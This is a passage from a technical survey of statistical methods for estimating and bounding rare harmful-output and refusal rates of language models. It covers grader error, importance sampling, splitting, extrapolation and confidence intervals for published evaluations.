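Piatti (2006), in *Learning under Prior Ignorance*, derives a cut-off from an assumption he calls quasi-perfection. He keeps only the priors under which, given the observed labels, it is at least K times as probable that all the labels are correct as that at least one is wrong, for a chosen K above 1. For ten observations, five of each kind, with s = 2, an error rate of 1% and K = 6.5, this keeps every t from 0.0000083 to 0.9999917, and the resulting limits are within one percentage point of the ordinary IDM's. With an error rate of 5%, no prior satisfies the assumption once K exceeds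 about 1.17. The assumption suits short tests with very accurate graders, but it is not credible for a record with 108 flags of which about 100 are false.

A human audit replaces some of the grader's labels with more reliable ones. If the auditors never err, a single output they label harmless brings the IDM's upper probability of failure below 1. If they have any chance of missing a failure, the theorem applies to their labels too.

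Suppose the grader labels 10,000 outputs, people review all 108 flags, and they confirm 8 failures. The 97.5% upper limit on the rate of confirmed failures is 0.16%. The developer still has to allow for failures that the grader missed, and can do so in two ways:

| Additional check | Further assumption | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grader catches 61 of 70 outputs known to be harmful | Failures in use are as easy to catch as those 70 | 0.16%/0.77 = 0.20% |
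| People read 1,000 random unflagged outputs and find no failure | None | 0.16% + 0.37% = 0.53% |

The random audit needs fewer assumptions but gives a higher limit. The 0.37% figure is the 97.5% limit from 1,000 trials with no failures, and it would not fall if the grader labelled a million more outputs. The audit also provides little information about the grader's sensitivity. If the failure rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 80%, 1,000 unflagged outputs contain on average only 0.2 missed failures. An automatic grader therefore saves a lot of human labour only if the developer has good evidence of its sensitivity from another source.

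Known bounds on the error rates can also help, but not within the IDM. Under the theorem, the range is vacuous even when the developer knows these rates exactly, and the 2005 paper shows that it remains vacuous when they are uncertain.

Shen and colleagues also use bounds, but without a set of priors. They take a small set of outputs with both human and automatic labels, and a much larger set with automatic labels only. From the small set they compute 75% credible intervals for the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate. They then choose the failure rate that makes all the labels most probable while keeping the sensitivity and false-positive rate inside those intervals. Bounds that are too tight bias the estimate, and loose ones hardly improve it.

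On SafeRLHF, a dataset for judging whether answers are safe, their method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that let the grader's error rates vary with its confidence reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. These results show that the estimates were more accurate, but not that an upper limit has 95% coverage. To get that coverage, the developer would need bounds much more reliable than 75% intervals.

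### When the grader changes between versions

Replacing the grader changes the flagged rate even if the system stays the same, and can hide a real change in the failure rate. Suppose the old grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the new one has 90% and 0.2%. The developer switches graders just as version 4 replaces version 3, and the true failure rate triples:

| | Flagged by old grader | Flagged by new grader |
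|---|---|---|
| Version 3 (true rate 0.1%) | 1.08% | 0.29% |
| Version 4 (true rate 0.3%) | 1.24% | 0.47% |

The developer's reports show a fall from 1.08% to 0.47%, although failures have become three times as common. To separate the effect of the new grader from the change in the system, the developer can run the new grader on the stored outputs of version 3, which gives a rate of 0.29%. The drop from 1.08% to 0.29% comes from the grader alone, because the outputs are the same. The rise from 0.29% to 0.47% under the new grader comes from the system, apart from chance. With 10,000 outputs per version, the rise from 29 flags to 47 is about two standard errors.

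To regrade old trials, the developer needs to have stored the complete outputs, including any actions an agent took, not just the labels. If the developer carries discounted counts forward, they need to recount the old failures with the new grader before adding them to the new ones. Human labels remain useful because the developer can run a replacement grader on the existing labelled set to measure its error rates, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

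Even if the developer uses the same grader throughout, its error rates can differ between versions of the system if the new version writes differently. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2% and the developer keeps correcting with the old value, the estimated failure rate rises by about 0.25 percentage points even though the true failure rate hasn't changed.

Correcting for the grader's mistakes can give badly wrong results if the correction uses the same error rates for every model. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's.

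Separate corrections for the two models removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends checking a grader's error rates on each model before using the same correction for both. For rare failures, this means people must label some outputs from every new version, including harmful ones, which are the hardest to find.

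## Can the same number of trials reveal more?

Nearly all trials drawn from ordinary use produce harmless outputs. Several methods make failures common during the test and then correct the estimate for this. They can estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 from a thousand or fewer labelled outputs, although a thousand ordinary trials would contain only 0.1 failures on average. But most of these methods don't give the upper limit with proven coverage that a safety claim needs.

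### Drawing trials where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q, in which failures are common, instead of the operational profile P. It then gives each trial the weight

w = P(input)/Q(input).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by n. This estimate is unbiased (right on average over repeated tests) as long as Q can produce every input that could fail under P.

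Suppose 1% of a chatbot's inputs are risky, and it fails on 5% of those and never on the rest. Its failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary trials would contain half a failure on average. If the developer makes half of the 1,000 inputs risky, the 500 risky trials contain about 25 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%.

The other 500 trials each have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. One failure among them counts as much as 99 risky failures and raises the estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%. If ordinary inputs fail once in 1,000 trials, the true overall rate is about 0.15%, but the test has a 61% chance of finding no ordinary failure and giving an estimate of about 0.05%. Otherwise the estimate is about 0.25% or more. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but each one typically misses it by about 0.1 percentage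 points or more.

The same imbalance raises the upper limit. If the test finds 25 risky failures and no ordinary ones, the 97.5% Clopper–Pearson upper limits are 7.3% for risky inputs and 0.74% for ordinary ones. Weighting these limits by each input type's share of real use gives a 95% upper limit of 0.80% on the overall rate. With 1,000 trials drawn from the operational profile, the limit would be 0.30% after no failures and 0.47% after one. Moving trials to a known weakness measures that weakness better but leaves fewer trials for inputs whose failures nobody has found yet, which largely determine the limit.

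### A test with a known input distribution

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with blanks, making a template with about 100,000 variants. A model failed a variant if most of its answers to it were wrong. The failures were concentrated on a few values. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

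They used the cross-entropy method to find a good Q. It starts with uniform draws and, over ten rounds, makes the values that appear in failed problems more probable. They then mixed in between 10% and 50% of the original distribution. With 10%, every problem keeps at least a tenth of its original probability, so no weight can exceed 10.

On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These rates are too low for an ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions to separate the models. The reduction in trials compared with uniform draws ranged from practically nothing to 156-fold. The largest reduction came from a template in which a single number accounted for 81% of one model's failures.

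Kim and colleagues' 99% intervals rely on the normal approximation. They checked coverage by repeating each test 100 times, and reported the settings in which coverage was within one percentage point of 99%. A developer can't make the same check, because it requires knowing the true failure rate. When a model never failed, Kim and colleagues reported an exact upper limit of 0.00053%, which is the ordinary two-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson limit for a million trials without a failure.

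Because the weights have a maximum, the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas could give an interval with proven coverage. But with a maximum weight of 10, the 95% upper limit after 1,000 trials without a failure would be about 3%, ten times the limit from the same number of ordinary trials.

The developer also has to know how probable each input is in real use. This is easy for inputs generated from a template, but nobody can state the probability of a particular user's conversation. The developer can instead sort inputs into kinds and estimate each kind's share from usage records, as in the example with risky inputs.

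### Reweighting whole answers

Importance sampling can also handle randomness in a model's answers to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the copy gives each of an answer's 100 tokens 5% less probability than the original, the weight is (1/0.95)^100, or about 170. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the copy close to the original.

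Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples per prompt with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the comparison left out prompts for which direct sampling found no failures, and the direct estimates are also imprecise. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

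A precise estimate for one prompt may also be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues made 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Continuing the partial answers that look risky

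Splitting keeps the original model but changes how often it continues each partial answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a version that works as follows:

1. The model begins 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001. Suppose ten of these beginnings look risky.
2. The method copies risky beginnings and drops some of the others until there are 500 of each.
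3. The risky group keeps its total weight of 0.01, so each copy now has a weight of 0.00002.
4. The model continues all 1,000 answers, and the method regroups them at later checkpoints.
5. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the beginnings; a poor grouping only makes it noisier. They tested the method on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and the grader's score later. Compared with direct sampling, it needed about half as many samples, while using the grader's score throughout needed 2.6 times as many and random grouping more than five times as many.

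Even with the best grouping, estimates from single runs of 14,336 stories had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of answers grows, but a normal interval would be unreliable when the estimates vary this much. The developer also can't apply Clopper–Pearson to the count of harmful answers, because many of the answers share a beginning and so are not independent.

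With splitting, all the text comes from the original model, so a developer can change the definition of failure after the test, for example by adopting a stricter grader. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, the estimates that used internal activations stayed within about 2% of the direct count. Two methods that had steered their sampling towards the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

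### Following a trend back to the rare rate

Extrapolation means measuring a failure where it is common and following the trend to where it is rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this with two related models, such as a model before and after safety training. The difference between the two defines a scale of models, and the failure becomes more common farther from the safer model. ALE uses unlabelled outputs to choose a point on the scale where failures should be frequent, then labels a single batch of 1,024 outputs from that point.

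The estimate for the safer model is

rate at the chosen point × e^(−slope × distance),

where the slope is the change in the logarithm of the failure rate per step along the scale. Normally, finding a slope would require measurements at several points. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that it equals an average over the failures at one point. For each failed output, ALE computes from the token probabilities how quickly the logarithm of that output's probability changes along the scale, and the average of these values estimates the slope.

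Suppose 12% of the batch fails, the slope is 1.5 and the safer model is five steps away. The estimate is 0.12 × e^(−7.5), or about 0.0066%. If the true slope were 10% lower, the failure rate would be about twice as high. The calculation also assumes that the slope stays the same over all five steps, which can't be confirmed from a batch taken at a single point.

The method did well in tests where versions of the model Qwen3-8B wrote short pieces of code and a failure was a security flaw. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. One of the other four was an eightfold underestimate, so multiplying an ALE estimate by three doesn't give a reliable upper limit. Even if the 41 results were independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of estimates off by more than a factor of three would extend to about 23%. They probably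 aren't independent, because they come from one base model and a few kinds of task.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same batches with importance sampling, and the results show that a few outputs can badly distort the estimate. For one target with a failure rate of about one in 10,000, the reweighted estimate was 11 times the direct count. They attribute such overestimates to a rare failure that appears once and accounts for the whole estimate. For another target, the batch contained none of the programs that accounted for the failures in the direct count, and the estimate was almost 80 times too low. ALE's extrapolation was within about a third of the direct count in both cases. Reweighting was often more accurate when the failures took only one form.

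When the model failed too often before safety training, the researchers used an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same training run as the pair. This seems promising for a developer who updates a system often, because one labelled batch gives estimates for both checkpoints. But it works only if the change between the checkpoints affected the failure being measured. A new kind of failure unrelated to that change would not become more common along the scale.

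Pernice and Aranguri published a related method, logit-path extrapolation, in May 2026. As Reichherzer and colleagues describe it, the method labels outputs at several points along such a scale and fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates. The article's title claims a 30-fold saving in outputs. In their example, Reichherzer and colleagues fitted a line to four points using a total of 4,096 outputs, about 87 times fewer than the direct counts required. The line's estimates came within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts, which they attribute partly to luck. With the same number of labels, the slope from a single point was more accurate than a line through four points.

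### From tested prompts to new ones

Methods that estimate a rate for one prompt leave open how bad the prompts outside the test could be. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from each tested prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the harmful behavior. If F(u) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most u, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds u is

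1 − F(u)^n.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. A test of 300 prompts has a 3% chance of including such a prompt, while 100,000 prompts in real use almost certainly include one. Since the test probably contains no such prompt, Jones and colleagues fitted a trend to the largest elicitation probabilities they observed and extended it. They reported that this method could predict harmful behavior at up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

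Angell and colleagues point out that the elicitation probabilities used in these forecasts may be far too low. Estimating each probability by sampling would have taken too much computation, so Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one particular harmful answer, even though a model can usually express the same harmful content in many ways.

Angell and colleagues then tested forecasts based on their own estimates. They used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of the 309 requests to forecast the worst cases among the rest, and found that the forecasts were reliable. But the test was fairly easy, because rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. It therefore provides little evidence about how reliable the forecasts would be for new topics or a thousandfold increase in scale.

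More accurate estimates for each prompt don't solve this problem, because a trend fitted to the tested prompts can't reveal a kind of prompt that the sample missed.

### How to score an estimate that is too low

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the best method can depend on how much worse it is to underestimate a rate than to overestimate it. They score an estimate p of a true rate θ by

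penalty = ∫ (t − θ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = θ to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large.

They compared methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most probable next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and came from more than four billion samples for each kind of input. The comparison covered three approaches:

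- **Importance sampling over inputs** often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition** splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if they were independent. It tended to give estimates that were too high.
- **Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method** moves through activations in stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. Six stages with a probability of 10% each would give one in a million. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered.

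With α = 1.5, the splitting method had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the decomposition had the lowest penalty because it tends to overestimate. The second ranking seems more relevant to a safety claim. But a method that overestimates on test problems could still underestimate on others, and the developer can't score an estimate for a real system without knowing the system's true failure rate.

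### A lower limit without sampling error

Nazeri and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for the lower limit only. They treat a model's possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Each branch's probability is the product of the token probabilities along it. They use the model's internal activations to guide a search for harmful branches, then add up the probabilities of those they find. Because the search finds only some of the harmful branches, the total can't exceed the true failure rate for that prompt.

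With a budget of 1,000 tokens per test, direct sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit was always zero. The search usually found some, and the highest lower limit it produced was about 1.3 in a million. The 95% upper limit for that test was 10%, because it was an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit based on the few dozen answers that the budget allowed. Upper limits across all the tests ranged from about 4% to 28%. The search can therefore refute a claim that a harmful answer is impossible, or rarer than some stated figure, but it can't show that a model is safe.

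The guarantee also depends on the grader. Nazeri and colleagues assume that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. In three of their four experiments the grader was a short list of words, so the lower limit applies to answers containing those words, whether or not those answers would help anyone cause harm.

In principle, the search could also produce an upper limit by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. This could work for a system that chooses among a few short replies. But a chatbot can word its replies in so many ways that the harmless answers a search could list would usually have a negligible total probability.

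### Guarantees, access and updates

| Method | Statistical guarantee | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials with Clopper–Pearson | Proven upper and lower limits | Outputs |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Unbiased estimate, usually with an approximate interval | Outputs and the probability of each input |
| Importance sampling over answers | Unbiased estimate | Model weights and token probabilities |
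| Weighted-ensemble splitting | Unbiased estimate, with an approximate interval for large samples | Partial answers, and internal activations for the best results |
| ALE and logit-path extrapolation | None for the extrapolated rate, only empirical support | Token probabilities of two related models |
| Forecasting from the worst prompts | None, only empirical support | Elicitation probability of each tested prompt |
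| Tree search | Proven lower limit for one prompt | Token probabilities and internal activations |

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers is mostly limited to the first two methods, while the company that built the model can use all of them.

After an update, all these estimates need redoing, but some of the work carries over. In importance sampling over inputs, the developer needs new trials but can keep the old Q, because the estimate is unbiased for any Q that can produce all the failing inputs. After a tree search, the developer can run the stored harmful answers through the new version once to get their new probabilities. The sum of these is a valid lower limit without another search.

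Old answers can help estimate the new version's failure rate if the developer knows their token probabilities under both versions. The developer weights each answer by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old version gave three harmful answers in 3,000 trials of a prompt, and the new version makes each of those answers five times as probable. The estimate for the new version is 3 × 5/3,000 = 0.5%, without labeling any new answers. Unlike a discount factor, these weights measure how the update changed the probability of each answer.

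But reweighting doesn't help if none of the 3,000 old answers was harmful, because the estimate is then zero whatever the update did.

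## What have applications to language models found?

The closest published work to the IDM for language models is HIP-LLM, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method for estimating how reliably a model completes tasks. Like the IDM, it uses a set of priors. It also lets results on one kind of task inform the estimate for a related kind. Its tests covered only common failures, since the models failed 9% to 58% of the tasks in each dataset.

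### How HIP-LLM combines different tasks

HIP-LLM divides a model's work into domains, and each domain into subdomains. In the experiments, the coding domain held basic Python problems (from the dataset MBPP) and data-science problems (DS-1000). The reasoning domain held yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ) and school reading tests (RACE-H). The calculation has four steps:

1. Each subdomain has its own success rate, drawn from Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν). Here μ is the expected success rate in the domain, and ν measures how closely the subdomains cluster around it. They have roughly the roles of t and s in the IDM.
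2. μ has a beta prior with parameters a and b, and ν has a gamma prior (a distribution over positive numbers) with parameters c and d.
3. The analyst gives a range for each of these four parameters instead of a single value. The program tries many combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results, which form an "envelope".
4. The operational profile supplies the weights for averaging subdomains into domains, and domains into an overall success rate.

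Subdomains in the same domain share μ and ν, so the estimate for a subdomain with few trials also uses evidence from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do not pool evidence between coding and reasoning, because they assume that the two depend on different skills.

In the experiments, a and b ranged from 1 to 12, so the expected failure rate before any data was between 8% and 92%, a narrower range than the IDM's. But some of these priors carried as much weight as about 25 imaginary observations, compared with one or two for the IDM. By a rough calculation, after 300 trials without a failure in a single subdomain, the highest expected failure rate would be above 1%, compared with 0.33% for the IDM with s = 1. A developer would have to choose different ranges for a and b when the failure is rare, and the result would depend on that choice.

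The operational profile had a large effect on models whose accuracy varied widely between datasets. GPT-4o answered 91% of BoolQ questions correctly but only 55% of RACE-H questions. Its failure rate in the reasoning domain is about 13% if RACE-H makes up 10% of use and about 41% if RACE-H makes up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change raises the failure rate only from about 11% to 15%.

### How wide are the envelopes?

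Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared their method with HiBayES, a framework that Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025. HiBayES also uses partial pooling, but it starts from uninformative priors and produces a single posterior. The comparison used a simulated system with a true success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 tasks. With the correct operational profile, the results were as follows:

| Method | Median estimate of the success rate | 90% interval |
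|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform prior for each subdomain | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

HIP-LLM's medians span 0.8 percentage points, while its 90% interval spans 6.5. Chance variation in the data therefore contributed far more uncertainty than the choice of prior. HIP-LLM's interval is about 18% wider than HiBayES's. All three intervals contain the true rate, but the comparison does not measure how often they would contain it in repeated simulations.

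Some of HIP-LLM's published results are inconsistent. In a second simulation with ten times as many tasks, two of its three ranges of medians lie entirely outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible because a distribution's median always lies inside its central 90% interval. In the results for real models, GPT-4o's accuracy on the four datasets, combined using the stated weights, gives an overall success rate of about 68%, the lowest of the four models. Yet the paper ranks it second and puts all four models between about 80% and 87%. The formulas may still be sound, but these numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

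Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also compared the features of their method with those of clustered standard errors, which Miller's 2024 paper for Anthropic, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends, but they did not run Miller's method. The clustered calculation adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster of related questions before squaring them, so failures that occur together widen the interval. Like the ordinary standard error, the clustered one is zero when a test has no failures.

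### From one task to 10,000

HIP-LLM also estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. For m independent tasks, this is (1 − θ)^m, the same formula as for a clean test. A rate that sounds low can still make a long clean run unlikely:

| Failure rate per task | Chance that 100 tasks are all clean | Chance that 10,000 tasks are all clean |
|---|---|---|
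| 1% | 37% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% |

The developer doesn't know θ, so the prediction has to average over the posterior. Under the IDM's most pessimistic prior with s = 1, the posterior after n clean trials is Beta(1, n), and the probability that the next m tasks are also clean is

n/(n + m).

After 300 clean trials, the lower probability of 10,000 clean tasks is therefore 300/10,300, or 2.9%. To raise it to 90%, the developer needs 90,000 clean trials. The developer needs about 284,000 to meet a stricter standard, which is 95% confidence that the failure rate is low enough to give a 90% chance of 10,000 clean tasks.

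After 300 clean trials, averaging (1 − θ)^m over the posterior gives a 2.9% probability of 10,000 clean tasks. Putting the expected failure rate of 0.33% into the formula instead would wrongly make that outcome practically impossible, because a single rate ignores the posterior probability that the true rate is much lower.

In the HIP-LLM experiments, the envelope for a clean run widened up to about six tasks and then narrowed. Such an envelope is widest when about one failure is expected in the run, because shorter runs will probably be clean and longer ones almost certainly won't be. For a failure rate of 0.01%, the prediction would be most uncertain for runs of about 10,000 tasks.

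### Tasks in fresh sessions and whole conversations

HIP-LLM covers only fresh sessions, so it excludes agents with memory. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure how much memory matters by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, and the stored conversation grew to about 201 kilobytes. They assumed that dependence grows in proportion to the stored text, and represented it by raising the success rate on BoolQ from 91.5% to 94% or 94.5%.

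The estimates shifted smoothly, which the paper interprets as a sign of robustness. But the experiment changed only the success rate and did not make outcomes depend on each other. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, clusters of failures could become more common even while the average success rate stays at 91.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents with memory.

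For future work, they suggest treating a whole interaction as one trial and allowing its steps to affect each other. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, uses this approach for multi-turn conversations. Its C3LLM framework defines a probability distribution over sequences of user messages and samples whole conversations from it. A conversation counts as a failure if it leads to a catastrophic response, and a Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the probability of failure.

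This interval is still valid if turns within a conversation depend on each other, provided that the conversations are independent, but it estimates the failure rate per conversation, not per turn. If each of ten turns independently had a 0.1% chance of failure, about 1% of conversations would fail.

C3LLM is mainly useful for showing that a risk exists, so its lower limit matters most. If three of 300 sampled conversations are failures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A critic can cite the lower limit as evidence of a risk of at least 0.2%, while a developer making a safety claim has to use the upper limit of 2.9%. Both figures apply only to the distribution of conversations that the tester chose, which may differ greatly from ordinary use.

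### A prior learned from public results

To save testing time, a developer may want to start from what is already known about similar systems. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a single prior in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They built it for AIMS, a competition in which a program predicts an AI system's benchmark score from at most 31 of the system's results.

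They started with 17.7 million public results, grouped into 11,251 records, each covering one system on one benchmark. The smoothed success rate of a record is

(successes + ½)/(successes + failures + 1).

The prior mean, m, is an average of these rates in which every benchmark counts equally. It uses only records for the same model if they cover at least two families of benchmarks, and otherwise the records for all models. The prior is worth two observations, so after n results from the new test, the predicted success rate is

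(2m + successes)/(2 + n).

Ergun and colleagues count results as evidence about the same system only if its whole configuration matches, including its reasoning settings. In the terms of the earlier sections, they set δ = 0 for every other configuration, then use the old results to form a prior worth two observations in total. After 31 matching results, the prior has only 2/33, or 6%, of the weight.

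They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. In the competition, their method scored 0.188, averaged over different numbers of observed results.

Ergun and colleagues also tested the method on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks. For each pair, they removed all records from the benchmark's family but kept the model's other results. The average score was 0.2003. Using a prior mean of 50% for every system gave 0.1996, so the millions of public results did not improve predictions on this set. The researchers acknowledge this and credit the method's performance to how quickly it adapts to new results. They did not test the coverage of its intervals.

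The method's smoothing formula also causes problems when failures are rare. It gives a failure rate of 2.4% for a record with no failures in 20 trials, but 0.17% for one with none in 300. If failures were rare in all the public tests, the prior mean would largely reflect the number of trials in those tests. The source data also mix different kinds of outcome, because in some benchmarks a "success" is a successful attack on the system. A developer would first have to select records that measure the same kind of harm.

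### One informative prior or the whole set?

The main argument for an informative prior is that it can give a useful prediction from very little data. After 31 clean trials with s = 1, the IDM's range for the expected failure rate is still 0 to 3.1%. If twenty similar systems each failed in about 5% of trials, ignoring that when testing the next one would waste relevant evidence. A single prior also produces a single prediction, which makes it easier to choose which system to test further.

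For rare failures, however, a prior worth only two observations can be strong. Suppose public results suggest an expected failure rate of 0.1%. The prior is then Beta(0.002, 1.998), which puts more than 98% of its probability on rates below one in 10,000 before the developer runs any trials. The public results don't justify that confidence. It arises because combining a low mean with a low prior strength pushes almost all the probability towards zero.

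New trials without failures don't correct the problem. After 31 of them, a prior mean of 0.1% gives an expected failure rate of 0.006%, and a prior mean of 1% gives 0.06%. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the second estimate is still ten times the first. A tenfold error like this would barely change the Brier score. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, predicting 1% instead raises the expected score by only 0.00008.

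The IDM avoids this dependence on one guess, and with s = 1 its upper limit has the same coverage guarantee as the Clopper–Pearson limit. It is therefore the better choice for a safety claim about a rare failure. An informative prior is better for planning tests and for failures common enough that the data quickly correct a bad guess.

### Refusal rates for individual prompts

An average failure rate can hide a prompt on which the system nearly always fails. Longjohn and colleagues addressed this in a 2025 workshop paper, which Kher and colleagues later extended. In one case study, they repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and estimated the probability that it would refuse each one, using a separate Beta(½, ½) prior for each request.

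They found that the model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time. But with 90% probability, at least one request had a refusal rate below 2%. A single answer to each request would have shown that the model could fail to refuse some requests, but not how often. It would also have overstated how many the model reliably refused. The posterior probability that the model reliably refused as many requests as the single run suggested was less than one in 100 million.

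Kher and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of trials by choosing each request according to the results so far. This gave no significant advantage in identifying which refusal rates exceeded 95%, but for thresholds of 80% or lower it saved between 54% and 84% of the trials. With their prior, a request must be refused 38 times in a row before there is a 95% probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95%, but only nine times for a threshold of 80%. At the higher threshold, the method therefore uses most of its trials to confirm that safe requests are safe.

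With s = 1, the IDM would require 59 and 14 refusals instead of 38 and nine. The choice of prior matters even more for the worst request. If all 3,800 trials were refusals, 38 for each of the 100 requests, each request would still have almost a 5% posterior probability of failing more than 5% of the time. If the requests are treated as independent, the probability that at least one fails that often would be about 99%.

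This high figure comes almost entirely from giving each request a separate prior. Partial pooling would lower it, because the clean results for 99 requests would count as evidence about the last one. But pooling assumes that the last request resembles the others, and a developer looking for an unusual weakness may not want to make that assumption. Kher and colleagues propose pooling as future work. They also note that their results apply only to the 100 chosen requests and do not estimate the failure rate on new ones.

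### What published evaluations report

In 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticised the common practice of reporting benchmark results as single numbers, including in the reports on Claude 3 and GPT-4o. They accept that such scores help to rank models and track progress, but a reader cannot tell from a score of 0% whether the test had 30 trials or 30,000.

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, gives enough information to calculate the missing intervals. It counted refusals to answer among 3,600 responses from each of four models. The intervals below are exact 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, and treat the responses as independent:

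| Model | Reported refusal rate | Refusals implied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0 | 0% to 0.10% |
| o4-mini | 0.03% | 1 | 0.0007% to 0.15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06% | 2 | 0.007% to 0.20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44% | 16 | 0.25% to 0.72% |

The first three intervals overlap too much to rank those models. GPT-4o clearly refused more often, but 14 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. In Zulu, it refused 2% of 400 questions, with an interval of 0.9% to 3.9%. Its overall rate of 0.44% is misleading because it weights all nine languages equally, and few real products receive equal numbers of questions in each language.

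*RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refused biology research prompts and gives a 95% Wilson interval for each rate. For a model that gave no refusals in 180 responses, the interval runs from 0% to 2.1%, close to the exact upper limit of 2.0%. But the test repeated each prompt five times, so the 180 responses probably came from 36 prompts. If the five responses to a prompt always agreed, the exact upper limit would be 9.7%.

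In *RefusalBench*, prompt framing mattered far more than either correction. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in their original form, with an interval of 0.1% to 3.1%, but refused 86.7% under another framing. The interval accounts for chance variation among prompts with one framing, but not for how users may frame theirs differently.

Reports on the newest models show why the number of trials matters when comparing versions. If AISI ran its supply-chain simulation 48 times per model, the 95% intervals for the attack rates would be about 17% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 480 runs per model, they would be about 25% to 34% and 4% to 9%. Readers can't tell which intervals apply from the reported percentages alone.

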